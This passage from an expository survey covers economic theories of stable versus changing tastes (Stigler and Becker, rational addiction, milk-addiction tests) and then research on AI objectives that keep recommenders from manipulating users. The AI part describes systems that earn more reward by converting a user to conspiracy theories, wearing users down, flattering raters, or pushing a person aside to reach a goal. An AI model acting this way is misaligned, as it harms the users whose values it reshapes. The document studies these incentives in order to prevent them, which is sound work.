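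Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they have not settled how to measure preference change, which baseline to use or how much influence to allow. They add that a baseline of no intervention could protect an addiction, and that a human tutor might be a better comparison in education. Until designers make these choices, no one can tell whether a particular recommender meets the constraints.

Some parts of the proposal need less inference. Designers can check whether article previews are accurate when the facts are known. They choose the labels, defaults and order of options, so they can record and limit these directly, whether or not the user has a settled preference between articles and clips.

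## Stable tastes as a convention in economics

Many economists who study changing behavior assume that people's tastes stay the same and look for another cause. Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) is a well-known defense of this approach. The title is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", which people usually take to mean that tastes differ and arguments cannot change them. Stigler and Becker suggest instead that there is no disputing about tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On this view, when behavior changes over time or differs between people, economists should look for differences in prices and incomes.

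"Prices" here includes shadow prices as well as store prices. In Stigler and Becker's model, people want things like warmth and shelter, which they produce from purchases, time and skill. The shadow price of each is the cost to the person of producing a little more of it, and it can change even when store prices and wages do not. Whether someone prefers wood or bricks depends on what they want to do with them, such as keep warm or build a shelter, according to an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A household that switches from wood to bricks may therefore value warmth and shelter exactly as before.

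### More listening from a fixed taste for music

The economist Alfred Marshall wrote that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that the taste stays the same while listening builds up "consumption capital", in this case skill at appreciating music.

For example, suppose a listener's appreciation, M, equals their skill times the hours they listen. It gives them utility of 4√M, and each hour takes time worth 2 units of utility to them. They listen until another hour would add less than 2 units.

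| | Skill | Shadow price of appreciation | Hours | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New listener | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Experienced listener | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The experienced listener spends twice as long on music and gets four times as much appreciation from it, but the formula 4√M has not changed. In Stigler and Becker's full model, listening now also builds skill for later, so some of a young person's listening is an investment.

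Greater skill does not necessarily lead a listener to spend more hours on music. If their demand for appreciation responded less to its shadow price, they might enjoy more music in less time.

With harmful addictions, past consumption reduces the capital. Suppose a dose of heroin at first gives a user 1 unit of euphoria, but past use later cuts this to half a unit, which doubles the shadow price of euphoria. If the user reduces euphoria only from 10 units to 8, their heroin use rises from 10 doses to 16. Stigler and Becker say that heroin use grows because demand for euphoria was insensitive to price in the first place, which reverses the common claim that addiction makes users insensitive to price.

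The listener's hours also fit a change in taste. At a skill of 2, t hours of music give utility of 4√(2t), or about 5.66√t. Someone whose skill stayed at 1 but whose utility from appreciation rose from 4√M to 5.66√M would choose the same hours, whatever their time was worth. Stigler and Becker themselves note that an economist could describe this case as a rise in the marginal utility of time spent on music.

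Measuring skill separately might help. *Demand*, a survey of research on the arts, cites Italian data in which people who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listen mainly to popular music. That fits the idea that skill widens what people enjoy, but people with broad tastes may also be more likely to take up an instrument.

### Rational addiction

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) developed the idea into a model of smoking, drinking and drug use. "Rational" here means that people follow a consistent plan that takes future effects into account, though they may still care very little about the future.

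A person's utility depends on their current consumption c of the addictive good, their consumption of other goods, and a stock S that summarizes past consumption of the addictive good. In the simplest version, the stock changes at the rate

c − δS,

where δ is how quickly the effects of past consumption fade. The full price of a cigarette is its store price plus the money value of the harm it will do later. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more in the future. This happens when

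(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS.

Here σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, and α_cS is how much a larger stock raises the value of consuming a little more. The right-hand side is how much the harm from each addition to the stock increases as the stock grows. People who discount the future heavily are therefore more prone to harmful addictions.

Strong addictions can produce a tipping point. Suppose two people have the same utility function and each smokes 0.6S − 1 cigarettes a day, where S is their stock of past smoking, half of which fades each year. At a stock of 10, they would smoke 5 a day, exactly replacing what fades. If one starts at 11 and the other at 9, they smoke 5.6 and 4.4 a day at first. Ten years later they smoke about 6.6 and 3.4, and the second is on the way to quitting. An observer might conclude that one had come to like smoking more and the other less, although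 their utility function had not changed. It stayed constant only because it includes the stock of past smoking, just as a reward function can stay constant if it includes hunger.

Becker and Murphy also drop part of the 1977 proposal. Stigler and Becker wrote that assuming different tastes had never helped explain any significant behavior, and they equally dismissed the idea that people discount the future. In the 1988 model, people differ in how heavily they discount the future, and this helps determine who becomes addicted.

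### The test that found milk addictive

The model predicts that expected future prices affect consumption today. If a government announces that cigarette taxes will rise next year, a smoker who plans ahead has a reason to cut down now, because smoking today will make them want more cigarettes when the price is higher. A smoker who ignores the future won't cut down until the price rises.

Researchers have usually tested this indirectly, with an equation such as

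c_t = a + b₁c_{t−1} + b₂p_t + b₃c_{t+1},

where c_t is consumption in year t and p_t is the price. A positive b₁ indicates that past consumption raises present consumption, and researchers take a positive b₃ as a sign of planning ahead.

Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard test for rational addiction to Canadians' consumption of milk, eggs and oranges. The results seemed to show that all three were rationally addictive, and that milk was more addictive than cigarettes.

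Persistence alone can make next year's consumption help predict this year's, even if nobody looks ahead. Suppose milk consumption, measured as a deviation from its average, equals 0.9 times the previous year's value plus a random change. The best linear prediction of one year's consumption from the years before and after then gives each a weight of 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.50. The later year helps with the prediction only because its consumption depends on the earlier year's.

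Researchers try to avoid the problem by using past and future prices to isolate the relevant variation in consumption. But in simulations by Auld and Grootendorst, false findings of addiction were likely when consumption was highly persistent, or when demand caused even a small part of the variation in prices. Auld and Grootendorst conclude that records of consumption over time will often not be enough to distinguish rational addiction from persistence.

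Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the milk addiction paradox*, defend the theory but propose a different test. They leave out next year's consumption and check whether next year's price helps explain this year's consumption. In their simulations, the new test distinguished planning ahead from persistence. They then applied it to the same Canadian data.

| Product | Estimated effect of next year's price | Standard error |
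|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.136 | 0.120 |

Only the estimate for cigarettes is statistically different from zero, so Dragone and Raggi conclude that cigarettes are rationally addictive and the other products are not. The cigarette result is fairly strong evidence that smoking falls before prices rise. The milk result is weaker evidence that milk drinkers do not plan ahead, because the milk estimate is twice as large as the cigarette estimate and Dragone and Raggi accept an effect in either direction as a sign of planning. They classify milk as non-addictive because its estimate is imprecise.

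### A finding or a tie-breaking assumption

Even a perfect test of whether people plan ahead would not show that their tastes are stable. A smoker might believe that smoking will change what they value, dislike that prospect, and cut down before a tax rise for that reason. Dragone and Raggi write that, in the model, past choices affect current preferences and people take into account how their behavior will affect their future preferences. The equations are the same whether an economist calls S a stock of capital or a cause of changing tastes.

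Economists can build different models on the assumption of stable tastes, so a failed prediction would not refute the assumption. Stigler and Becker predicted that taxes on harmful addictive goods would have relatively little effect on addicts. In Becker and Murphy's model, the effect of a price change can grow over time when an addiction is strong. Evidence for one prediction over the other would favor the model behind it, but both models assume stable tastes.

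Stable taste is therefore a tie-breaking assumption, and Stigler and Becker come close to saying so. They write that their thesis cannot be proved directly and that economists should choose between the two views of taste by asking which is more productive. Their main argument is that an economist who attributes a change in behavior to tastes usually stops looking for other causes. Changing tastes offer "endless degrees of freedom", whereas explanations based on prices have to fit the rule that people demand less of something when its price rises.

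Stigler and Becker give the example of economic development, which usually changes the behavior of the young more than that of the old. A common explanation is that young people are more easily drawn away from tradition. Stigler and Becker suggest instead that older people have invested in skills suited to the old way of life and have fewer years left to benefit from new ones. If so, older people whose skills suit the new conditions should adapt more readily than others their age, and researchers can check whether they do.

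This is a good reason to look for such causes, but the argument only works if the analyst can measure the consumption capital or tie it to recorded experience. If the analyst can assume that the stock rises or falls whenever behavior changes, it is as flexible an explanation as a changing taste. Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) extended the approach with two broad stocks, personal capital from past experience and social capital from the influence of others, which cover habits, advertising and peer pressure. Stigler and Becker "define changes in taste out of existence", according to a critical commentary in Mises Daily.

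### Letting tastes change as little as possible

Other economists allow tastes to change and ask how much change the data require. They start from revealed preference, the idea that someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another prefers the first. Suppose a consumer buys tobacco and food in two years:

| | Price of tobacco | Price of food | Units bought (tobacco, food) | Cost | Cost of the other year's basket |
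|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | 1 | 4, 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Year 2 | 1 | 2 | 2, 5 | 12 | 8 |

In each year, the consumer could have bought the other year's basket and had money left over. No fixed set of tastes can explain both choices if the consumer always prefers more to less and chooses what they like best.

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, resolve such contradictions by adding a changing term to a fixed utility function:

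utility in year t = v(basket) + α_t × tobacco.

A negative α means that the consumer likes tobacco less than v alone implies. Dividing α by λ, the value to the consumer of an extra unit of money, converts the change in taste into a price. The consumer behaves like someone with fixed tastes who faces a "virtual price" for tobacco of p − α/λ. Adams and colleagues compare a loss of taste for tobacco to a tax.

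In the example, a virtual price above 3 in year 2 removes the contradiction, because the year 1 basket would then cost more than the one the consumer bought. At exactly 3, both baskets would cost 16. Since the actual price is 1, the "taste tax" must be more than 2 per unit.

Adams and colleagues prove that changing the taste for a single good can explain any set of purchases, as long as the consumer buys a different amount of that good in each period. If the good is tobacco, for example, the analyst can set its virtual price so high that tobacco outweighs everything else in a basket. Each choice then reveals only a preference for the chosen basket over baskets with less tobacco, so the choices cannot contradict each other. If the consumer buys the same amount of tobacco in two periods, this method cannot remove a contradiction between their other purchases.

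The data also don't limit how large the change in taste could be, since a higher virtual price would fit them equally well. Adams and colleagues choose the solution with the smallest sum of squared α's. This is a tie-breaking assumption, like the fewest-switches rule for reward functions, but it minimizes the size of the changes rather than their number.

Which change in tastes is smallest depends on the measure. Suppose λ, the value of money, is 1 in year 1 of the example. The size of α in year 2 must then be at least 0.5 + 2λ, using the year 2 value of λ. If λ is still 1 in year 2, the minimum is 2.5, which gives a taste tax of 2.5. If λ falls to 0.1, the minimum is 0.7, but the taste tax is 7. Minimizing the size of α can therefore increase the taste tax, which is the measure that Adams and colleagues consider easier to interpret.

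### British smokers

Adams and colleagues applied the method to British household surveys from every second year between 1980 and 2000. They studied people aged 25 to 35 in 1980 and compared those who had left school by 15, the legal minimum, with those who had stayed longer. In each group, they estimated what light, moderate and heavy smokers would buy with just enough money to buy what the group had bought two years earlier.

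At these spending levels, the share of the budget that moderate smokers spent on tobacco fell from 8.3% to 6.7% in the less educated group and from 3.6% to 0.6% in the more educated group. Tobacco became more expensive relative to other goods, but this could not by itself explain the changes in any group. Explaining them also required a shift in taste away from tobacco, and that shift was larger for the more educated groups. The difference between education levels was statistically significant for light and moderate smokers but not for heavy smokers.

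Adams and colleagues then left out light smokers and allowed for a link between smoking and drinking. The difference between education levels remained significant only for moderate smokers who drank little. Tastes changed very little among heavy smokers who drank heavily.

The results depend on several assumptions. Because the surveys interviewed different people each time, Adams and colleagues assume that the order of smokers within each education group, from lightest to heaviest, stayed the same. They also assume that all the groups share a utility function and that only the taste for tobacco changed. Finally, they assume that past smoking does not affect present utility, and they used data from every second year partly to make this more plausible. If past smoking does matter, as in Becker and Murphy's model, what looks like a change in taste may be the effect of a falling stock of past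 smoking.

Some of the measured change in taste may also be a change in beliefs. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45.2% to 83.3% among the more educated and from 39.8% to 72.4% among the less educated. Someone who had always wanted a healthy heart could give up cigarettes after learning that smoking damages it. Adams and colleagues would record a loss of taste for tobacco, while Stigler and Becker would say that the person's tastes were the same and that they had learned more about the harms of smoking.

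### Taxes that arrive with campaigns

Governments often raise cigarette taxes while also discouraging smoking in other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of prices. Rees-Jones and Rozema (2023), in *Price Isn't Everything*, studied 150 changes in American state cigarette taxes between 1989 and 2009. They measured smoking among pregnant women, because birth certificates provide comparable monthly records.

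In the months around a tax change, newspapers published more headlines about cigarettes and states restricted smoking in more places. States that changed their taxes also budgeted about twice as much per person for antismoking programs as the comparison states did. When Rees-Jones and Rozema controlled for these factors and for the tobacco industry's political donations, the estimated response to the tax itself fell by roughly half. This figure is approximate because the factors did not vary at random and the researchers could only measure them imperfectly.

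The same controls weaken an important piece of evidence for rational addiction. In 2001, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found that smoking fell after states had passed a tax increase but before it took effect, as the theory predicts. Rees-Jones and Rozema found that this result disappeared once they added the controls. Smoking declined gradually before the tax change, with no sudden drop when states announced or introduced it. They conclude that, with so much else changing, it is difficult to test whether smokers consider future prices, not that smokers ignore them.

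Campaigns that accompany taxes can also mislead an analyst who looks for the smallest change in taste needed to explain behavior. If a campaign reduces smoking just as the price rises, the higher price may be enough to explain the whole fall, even with fixed tastes. The analyst would then find no change in taste, even if the campaign had caused one.

Not all of the factors other than the tax work by changing tastes. A ban on smoking in restaurants makes smoking less convenient, and a news story may inform people about its risks. Stigler and Becker could treat both as changes in shadow prices. The half of the response that Rees-Jones and Rozema attribute to other factors therefore does not measure changed values.

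### Philosophers on fixed desires

Philosophers have asked which changes in preference are compatible with the assumption of fixed tastes. Bradley (2008) compares three models in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*. The first explains every change by new information, while a person's fundamental beliefs and desires stay the same. The second also allows the person's initial beliefs to change, and the third allows fundamental desires to change too.

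The app's user could move from articles to clips because they learn that most of the app's articles are poor, start to doubt their old assumptions about which sources to trust, or stop caring so much about being well informed. Only the last would be a change in fundamental desires.

Dietrich and List (2011) argue in *A model of non-informational preference change* that standard models do not allow for genuine preference change or account for changes caused by experience. In their model, each option has many features, but only some motivate the person at a given time. If the user begins to care about how much effort reading takes, they may switch from articles to clips without having learned anything about either. A defender of stable tastes could reply that the user has always had the same rule for which features matter in which circumstances. That reply would again keep tastes fixed by adding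 something to the description.

### Which influences count as changing someone's values

If tastes are stable by assumption, nothing an app does can change its users' values. Stigler and Becker apply this assumption even to false advertising. In their model, an advertisement makes people believe, correctly or incorrectly, that a product gives them more of what they want. This lowers the shadow price of what they want without changing their tastes. They could say that Bob, who came to want conspiracy theories after seeing some, had built up the capital to enjoy them. A designer who adopted this convention could promise not to change users' values and would keep the promise whatever the app did.

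An influence can be harmful even if tastes are stable. Stigler and Becker conclude that someone who accurately foresaw the consequences of using heroin would be worse off if prevented from using it. Bob did not foresee what the first video would do to him, so that conclusion does not apply to him.

The method of Adams and colleagues has nearly the opposite problem, because it treats anything that prices and budgets cannot explain as a change in taste. A designer who used it to detect manipulation could therefore penalize an app for telling its users the truth, as with the penalty on preference shifts described earlier.

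## What anti-manipulation objectives assume about how people change

Designers who want an AI system not to manipulate its users must decide which changes in a user count as manipulation. In an example from Carroll and colleagues (2024), Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If Alice is present-biased, the assistant should probably refuse. If her doctor has since told her that she can eat what she likes, it should probably place the order. A third possibility is that the assistant has spent months soothing her worries about her health, because contented users give higher ratings. Her request is the same in all three cases, so any rule for responding to it assumes something about why she changed.

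### Why a system gains from changing its users

Carroll and colleagues model such situations as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- the situations s that the world can be in
- the cognitive states θ that the person can be in
- the actions a that the system can take
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next situation and cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action
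- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state.

The transition rule includes the preference dynamics, and the sequence of cognitive states determines the reward path. Each reward function scores every action, including those the system might take when the person is in a different state. In the earlier example, Bob's reward function before his conversion scores conspiracy theories at −100, even in a future where he believes them.

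A system that satisfies people's preferences as they arise maximizes

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …,

where each step counts according to the person's state at that step. Recommenders that maximize clicks over a long period do roughly this. In Bob's case, each step without conspiracy theories is worth 10 to him before he believes them. Over H steps, leaving him alone earns 10H. Always showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 for the first step and 100 for each later one, or 100H − 200 in total. With two steps, leaving him alone is better, by 20 to 0. With three, converting him is better, by 100 to 30.

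Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions, predictable transitions and an irreversible change. If the change lets the system get a higher long-run average reward than it ever could otherwise, the change is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

The incentive can arise even if the person's preferences between actions stay the same. In another example from the paper, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence puts them in a state where both scores are 20 points higher, at 25 and 20. They still prefer inaction by 5 points, but the system gets a higher total by influencing them repeatedly. Although their choices cannot reveal the 20-point increase, it affects the total because the system adds up scores from different periods, which assumes that the scores are comparable.

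The model also doesn't solve the problem of separating values from everything else. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person in their current state. They say that a change in beliefs should generally not count as a change in the reward function, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate the two, so they include both in the cognitive state.

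Even perfect knowledge of every reward function would not settle which one a system should serve. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even when she is tired. This example has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would side with Bob's preferences before the change but with Diana's after it, and no rule that uses only the numbers can do both.

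### Keeping the original reward function

One proposal is to infer a person's reward function before deployment and have the system optimize it from then on. The designer infers the function from the person's early choices or ratings, usually with the logit rule, and doesn't update it if the person later changes. This assumes that the early choices expressed the person's values, and that later choices don't differ because the person has learned something.

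This removes the direct reward for making people easier to please, but it can trap them in their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first endorses unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot may keep encouraging them even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him and try to restore his belief if he has doubts. Updating the reward function from time to time may not help, because a user whose preferences the system has kept from changing may express the same ones again.

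The system may also still have a reason to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each further period at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because his original reward function still favors poetry.

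The article-and-clip example shows why the choice between the original reward function and an updated one matters. Suppose the app also offers podcasts, which are always worth 1 more to the user than a clip. It offers clips alongside either articles or podcasts, but never offers articles alongside podcasts. In week 1, the app infers that an article is worth 1.386 more than a clip. By week 10, the user picks articles over clips only 60% of the time but still picks podcasts 73% of the time. If the app updates its estimates with the noise fixed at 1, it infers that an article is now worth 0.405 more than a clip.

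The app now has one slot to fill with either an article or a podcast. It picks the article under the original reward function and the podcast under the updated one. Which choice is better depends on why the user changed. They may have learned that only 35% of the app's articles are good, or the app may have worn them down until they stopped looking closely at articles before choosing.

| What happened | True worth of an article over a clip | Loss with the original function (article) | Loss with the updated function (podcast) |
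|---|---|---|---|
| The user learned that fewer articles are good | 0.405 | 0.595 | 0 |
| The app wore the user down | 1.386 | 0 | 0.386 |

If the user learned something, keeping the original function overrides an informed choice, but if the app wore them down, updating the function rewards the app for doing so. For example, suppose the app earns more from podcasts. Replacing an article with a podcast is a loss of 0.386 under the app's week 1 estimate of the user's values, but a gain of 0.595 under its estimate after it has worn the user down.

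### Penalizing shifts away from a baseline

An intermediate proposal is to let preferences change but penalize changes that the recommender causes. Carroll and colleagues (2022) start from records of which items a recommender showed and which users picked. They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers u and an item's features as a list x. To get the item's worth to the user, they multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results. They assume that users choose by the logit rule, with a noise level the designer knows.

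A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates make the recorded choices likely under the logit rule. The designer can then simulate a new recommender before deploying it. The recommender offers some items, the simulated user picks one, the network updates its estimate, and the process repeats.

To measure the recommender's influence, the designer needs to know how preferences would have changed without it. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare the user with someone who could see and consider all the available content. Since nobody can do that, they use a recommender that shows random content, and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". Their training objective scores each item the user picks in three ways and adds the scores with equal weight:

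- its worth under the user's current preferences
- its worth under the user's initial preferences
- its worth under the preferences the user would have had with random content.

In their simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's worth is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a recommender moves a user from 130° to 270° and shows items at 270°, while random content would have moved the user to 80°. Each item is worth 1 under the user's current preferences, −0.77 under the initial ones, and −0.98 under those that random content would have produced. These three values add up to −0.75. If the recommender had left the user at 130° and shown items there, the total would have been 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64.

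Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders that maximized only next-step engagement with others that planned ahead. The simulated users' preferences started near 130° and tended to drift toward 80° when the users saw random content. Users chose most consistently when their preferences were near 270°, so engagement was highest there.

| Recommender | Score under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural shifts |
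|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement and moved users strongly toward 270°. Adding the penalty cut that engagement by about 30%, but the recommender did far better on the other two scores.

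In these tests, the researchers gave the recommenders access to the users' true preference dynamics. They also tested the more realistic case where the designer has to train and evaluate recommenders using the learned model of users. The penalized recommender's true total was then 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalized one. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalized total at 7.17, more than twice its true value, which made the manipulative recommender look much less harmful than it was.

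The simulation shows that the method can work when the assumed choice rule is right. The simulated users' beliefs about what the recommender would show them next affected how their preferences changed, but never directly affected which of the available items they picked. No user could avoid an article because they expected it to be bad, so the simulation could not test whether the method would mistake such a belief for a preference.

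Carroll and colleagues call a known choice rule "almost a necessity" and acknowledge that several estimates of a user's preferences may imply the same choices. In the simulation, the mathematical form they assumed for the estimates was enough to recover good ones. When they gave the choice rule the wrong noise levels, larger errors led to worse predictions of users' choices. A designer could use this check to reject a rule that predicts badly, but not to choose between explanations that predict equally well.

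The baseline also affects what the penalty discourages. If only 35% of the app's articles are good, users who see random articles will eventually find this out too. The app will incur a penalty if its users learn this on the first day, but not if they learn it at the same pace as they would from random articles. But if the random recommender has the same autoplay and endless scrolling as the real one, it may wear users down just as much, and the method will treat that effect as natural.

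### Learning from people the system cannot influence

A designer could also infer values only from sources the system cannot affect, such as a survey completed before launch or a randomly chosen group of people who do not use the system. The system could then learn more about what these people value, but could not make its task easier by changing their values.

Independent raters do not automatically qualify, because a system rated by outsiders has a direct incentive to influence them (Carroll et al., 2024). A designer would have to keep the raters away from anything the system could use to persuade them.

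A comparison group could supply the data for what Carroll and colleagues call the natural-shifts objective. It scores the system's action at time t as

Σ_θ P(θ at time t if the system does nothing) × R_θ(action).

This objective weights each reward function by how likely the person would have been to have it without the system. Unlike an objective based on the person's original reward function, it allows for growing up, aging and other changes that would have happened anyway. The designer still needs a choice rule to infer the comparison group's values from its behavior.

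Random assignment would make the comparison group a good guide to how the system changes people's choices, but it would not show whether the system did this by informing them, tiring them or changing what they care about. The objective treats the comparison group's values as the standard whatever the cause, which excludes the possibility that users have learned something worthwhile from the system. For example, people who have never used the app may expect 59.7% of its articles to be good. An app that served these people's preferences would keep giving articles to a user who knows that only 35% are good.

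The standard also fails for Derek. Without the system, he would never have become a poet but would still want to be one, so the natural-shifts objective still encourages him to become one.

### Shorter horizons and rotating users

Another approach is to remove the reward for changing people. A system that optimizes only the next step has no incentive to take a loss now to make the user easier to please later. It would not show Bob a conspiracy theory, because that scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10. It needs only data on immediate reactions and no definition of natural change. But it treats each click as an expression of current values, so it rules out tiredness, defaults and false beliefs as explanations.

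The approach also assumes that harmful influence initially lowers the system's reward. But clickbait brings an immediate gain and disappoints people later, so a short horizon encourages it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. In the 2022 simulation, the recommender that considered only the next step also pushed users toward 270°, though less strongly than the one that planned ahead.

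The timing of the rating matters too. If Bob rates the first conspiracy theory only after it has converted him, he gives it 100 instead of −100, so a single step is enough to make converting him worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem when developers train language models on people's ratings of finished answers, because flattery or a show of authority within an answer can raise its rating.

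It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each video partly by predicting how long the user would keep watching during the session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a designer repeatedly retrains such a system on its own results, its choices approach those of a system that plans for the whole session, provided its predictions are accurate enough.

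A designer could also rotate users among several separately trained systems, so that a system that changes a user rarely gets the benefit. Suppose Bob visits one of ten systems at random at each step, each maximizes only its own total, and the others will keep him a believer once he is converted. The system that converts him loses 110 points, because it gets −100 instead of 10, and then gains 90 extra points each time he returns. If it were the only system Bob used, it would make up the loss in two more steps. With ten systems, it gains only 9 extra points per step on average, so it needs 13. Rotation therefore makes manipulation less attractive but does not rule it out over long horizons, and it offers no protection if the ten systems share one objective.

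Neither a short horizon nor rotation prevents accidental influence. An app could still wear its users down and then respond to their new choices as if their values had changed. Path-specific objectives exclude only the reward a system gains through changes in users' preferences. This targets the incentive more precisely but requires a causal model of the user.

### Influence that every version of a person would accept

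Carroll and colleagues (2024) also propose allowing influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. A policy for the system qualifies if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach. The system then picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy can beat under one of these reward functions without scoring lower under another.

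For example, suppose Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they had taken up, but in every state Taylor ranks staying undecided last. The system may therefore encourage either career. Because the rule never compares scores from different states, a constant such as the 20 points in the earlier example has no effect.

The rule's main drawback is that it often permits no action. Bob objects to conspiracy theories before his conversion, and Diana objects to nudges when she is tired, so the system must leave them both alone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no helpful policy qualifies, designers should reconsider whether to build the system.

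The rule also needs the most data, because the designer has to know the reward functions of states the user has never been in. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning them from other people who are in those states. This assumes that people in the same cognitive state have the same reward function, and that their states change in the same way. A believer in conspiracy theories would then show what Bob would value if the system converted him. But people who became believers on their own may always have been more drawn to such ideas than Bob, and the method assumes there are no such stable differences unless its description of cognitive states captures them.

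Since cognitive states include beliefs, even a mistaken belief can block an improvement. Suppose doing nothing means the app keeps serving articles, and the user has learned that few of them are good. Switching to podcasts scores 0.595 higher than doing nothing under the user's current reward function, but 0.386 lower under the week 1 function. The rule therefore forbids a switch that the better-informed user wants. Carroll and colleagues mention that a designer could instead score everything as the person would if their beliefs were correct, but the designer would then have to separate beliefs from preferences.

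### Treating beliefs and preferences separately

Constructive alignment, the 2026 proposal described earlier, makes that separation in its model, where θ stands for preferences alone. Kanwal and Tran also separate the system's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how it frames options, so designers can consider the effects of each.

Their limit on influence compares the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. At each time t, they measure

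Δ(t) = d(average θ under π, average θ under π₀),

where d is some measure of distance. They limit both Δ(t) at each step and its sum over the whole period. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large effects. If a news app were equally likely to push a user one unit to the political left or one unit to the right, the user's average position would not move, and Δ would be zero.

Their rule against making factual beliefs less accurate would, in principle, distinguish informing the app's user from misleading them. Suppose the user's estimate of the share of articles that are good falls from 59.7% to 35.1%. The rule allows this if the true share is 35%, because the estimate has become more accurate, but forbids it if the true share is 59.7%.

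To apply the rule, however, the designer has to know that the user's estimate fell. The same choices could also mean that the user came to value good articles less.

### The assumptions side by side

| Objective | Change it accepts | Tie-breaking assumption | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve current preferences over a long period | Any | Current choices express current values, and scores from different periods are comparable | Tiredness, defaults or false beliefs caused the new choices |
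| Keep the original reward function | None | The first choices expressed the person's values | The person has since learned something |
| Penalize shifts away from a random recommender | Whatever would happen with random content | The choice rule and its noise level are known | Beliefs, defaults or unmodeled noise caused the new choices |
| Learn only from people the system cannot influence | Whatever would happen without the system | Those people's values are the right standard for users | Users learned something worthwhile from the system |
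| Shorten the horizon or rotate users | Any that the system has no incentive to plan | Clicks express current values, and harmful influence is costly at first | Tiredness, defaults or false beliefs caused the clicks |
| Allow only unambiguously desirable influence | Changes that no reachable state scores below inaction | People in the same cognitive state share a reward function | Stable differences separate those people from the user |
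| Limit influence on preferences and errors in beliefs (constructive alignment) | Limited shifts from a chosen baseline | The system can infer beliefs and preferences separately | Depends on the model used to infer them |

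## Whether the causal structure behind path-specific objectives can be learned

A path-specific objective gives an AI system credit for the results of its actions, except those it achieves by changing something the designer wants it to leave alone. For a recommender, that is usually the user's preferences. The recommender can still respond when preferences change, but it gains nothing by changing them. To train such a system, the designer needs a causal model of the user, which may be impossible to learn even with unlimited experiments.

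### Giving no credit for changed tastes

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Suppose an app's action affects what a user views, and viewing affects both the user's taste and whether they click on the next item. Taste affects clicks too. The action then reaches the click along two paths:

- action → viewing → click
- action → viewing → taste → click

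An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the diagram working as before. For example, an experimenter who assigns screen layouts at random intervenes on the action. The total effect of an action on clicks includes both paths, while a path-specific effect includes only the paths the analyst selects. To exclude the path through taste, the analyst lets viewing change as it would under the new action but gives taste the value it would have had under a default action.

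Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a training objective. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and a system could easily do harm by influencing it deliberately. Users' political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical to write down which beliefs users should have. The objective scores an action a as

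U(a, π, Z(ā), ε),

where U is the total reward, π is the policy the system will follow afterwards, and ε stands for all the chance factors that affect the outcome. Z(ā) is the course the delicate state would have taken under the default action ā. An ordinary objective would use Z(a), the course it takes under the action itself.

In the earlier example, each conspiracy theory scores −100 before Bob's conversion and 100 after it. If the default is to show him nothing, Bob never converts, so every conspiracy theory scores −100 under the path-specific objective. Over three steps, always showing him conspiracy theories gives a total of −300 instead of 100, and leaving him alone gives 30.

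The objective does not penalize changes in the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An agent that maximizes ordinary reward pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is the delicate state, pushing earns nothing and the agent takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

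### Slower drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have evolved, and they tried all three on a simulated recommender.

| Method | Assumption about users' preferences | Version in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
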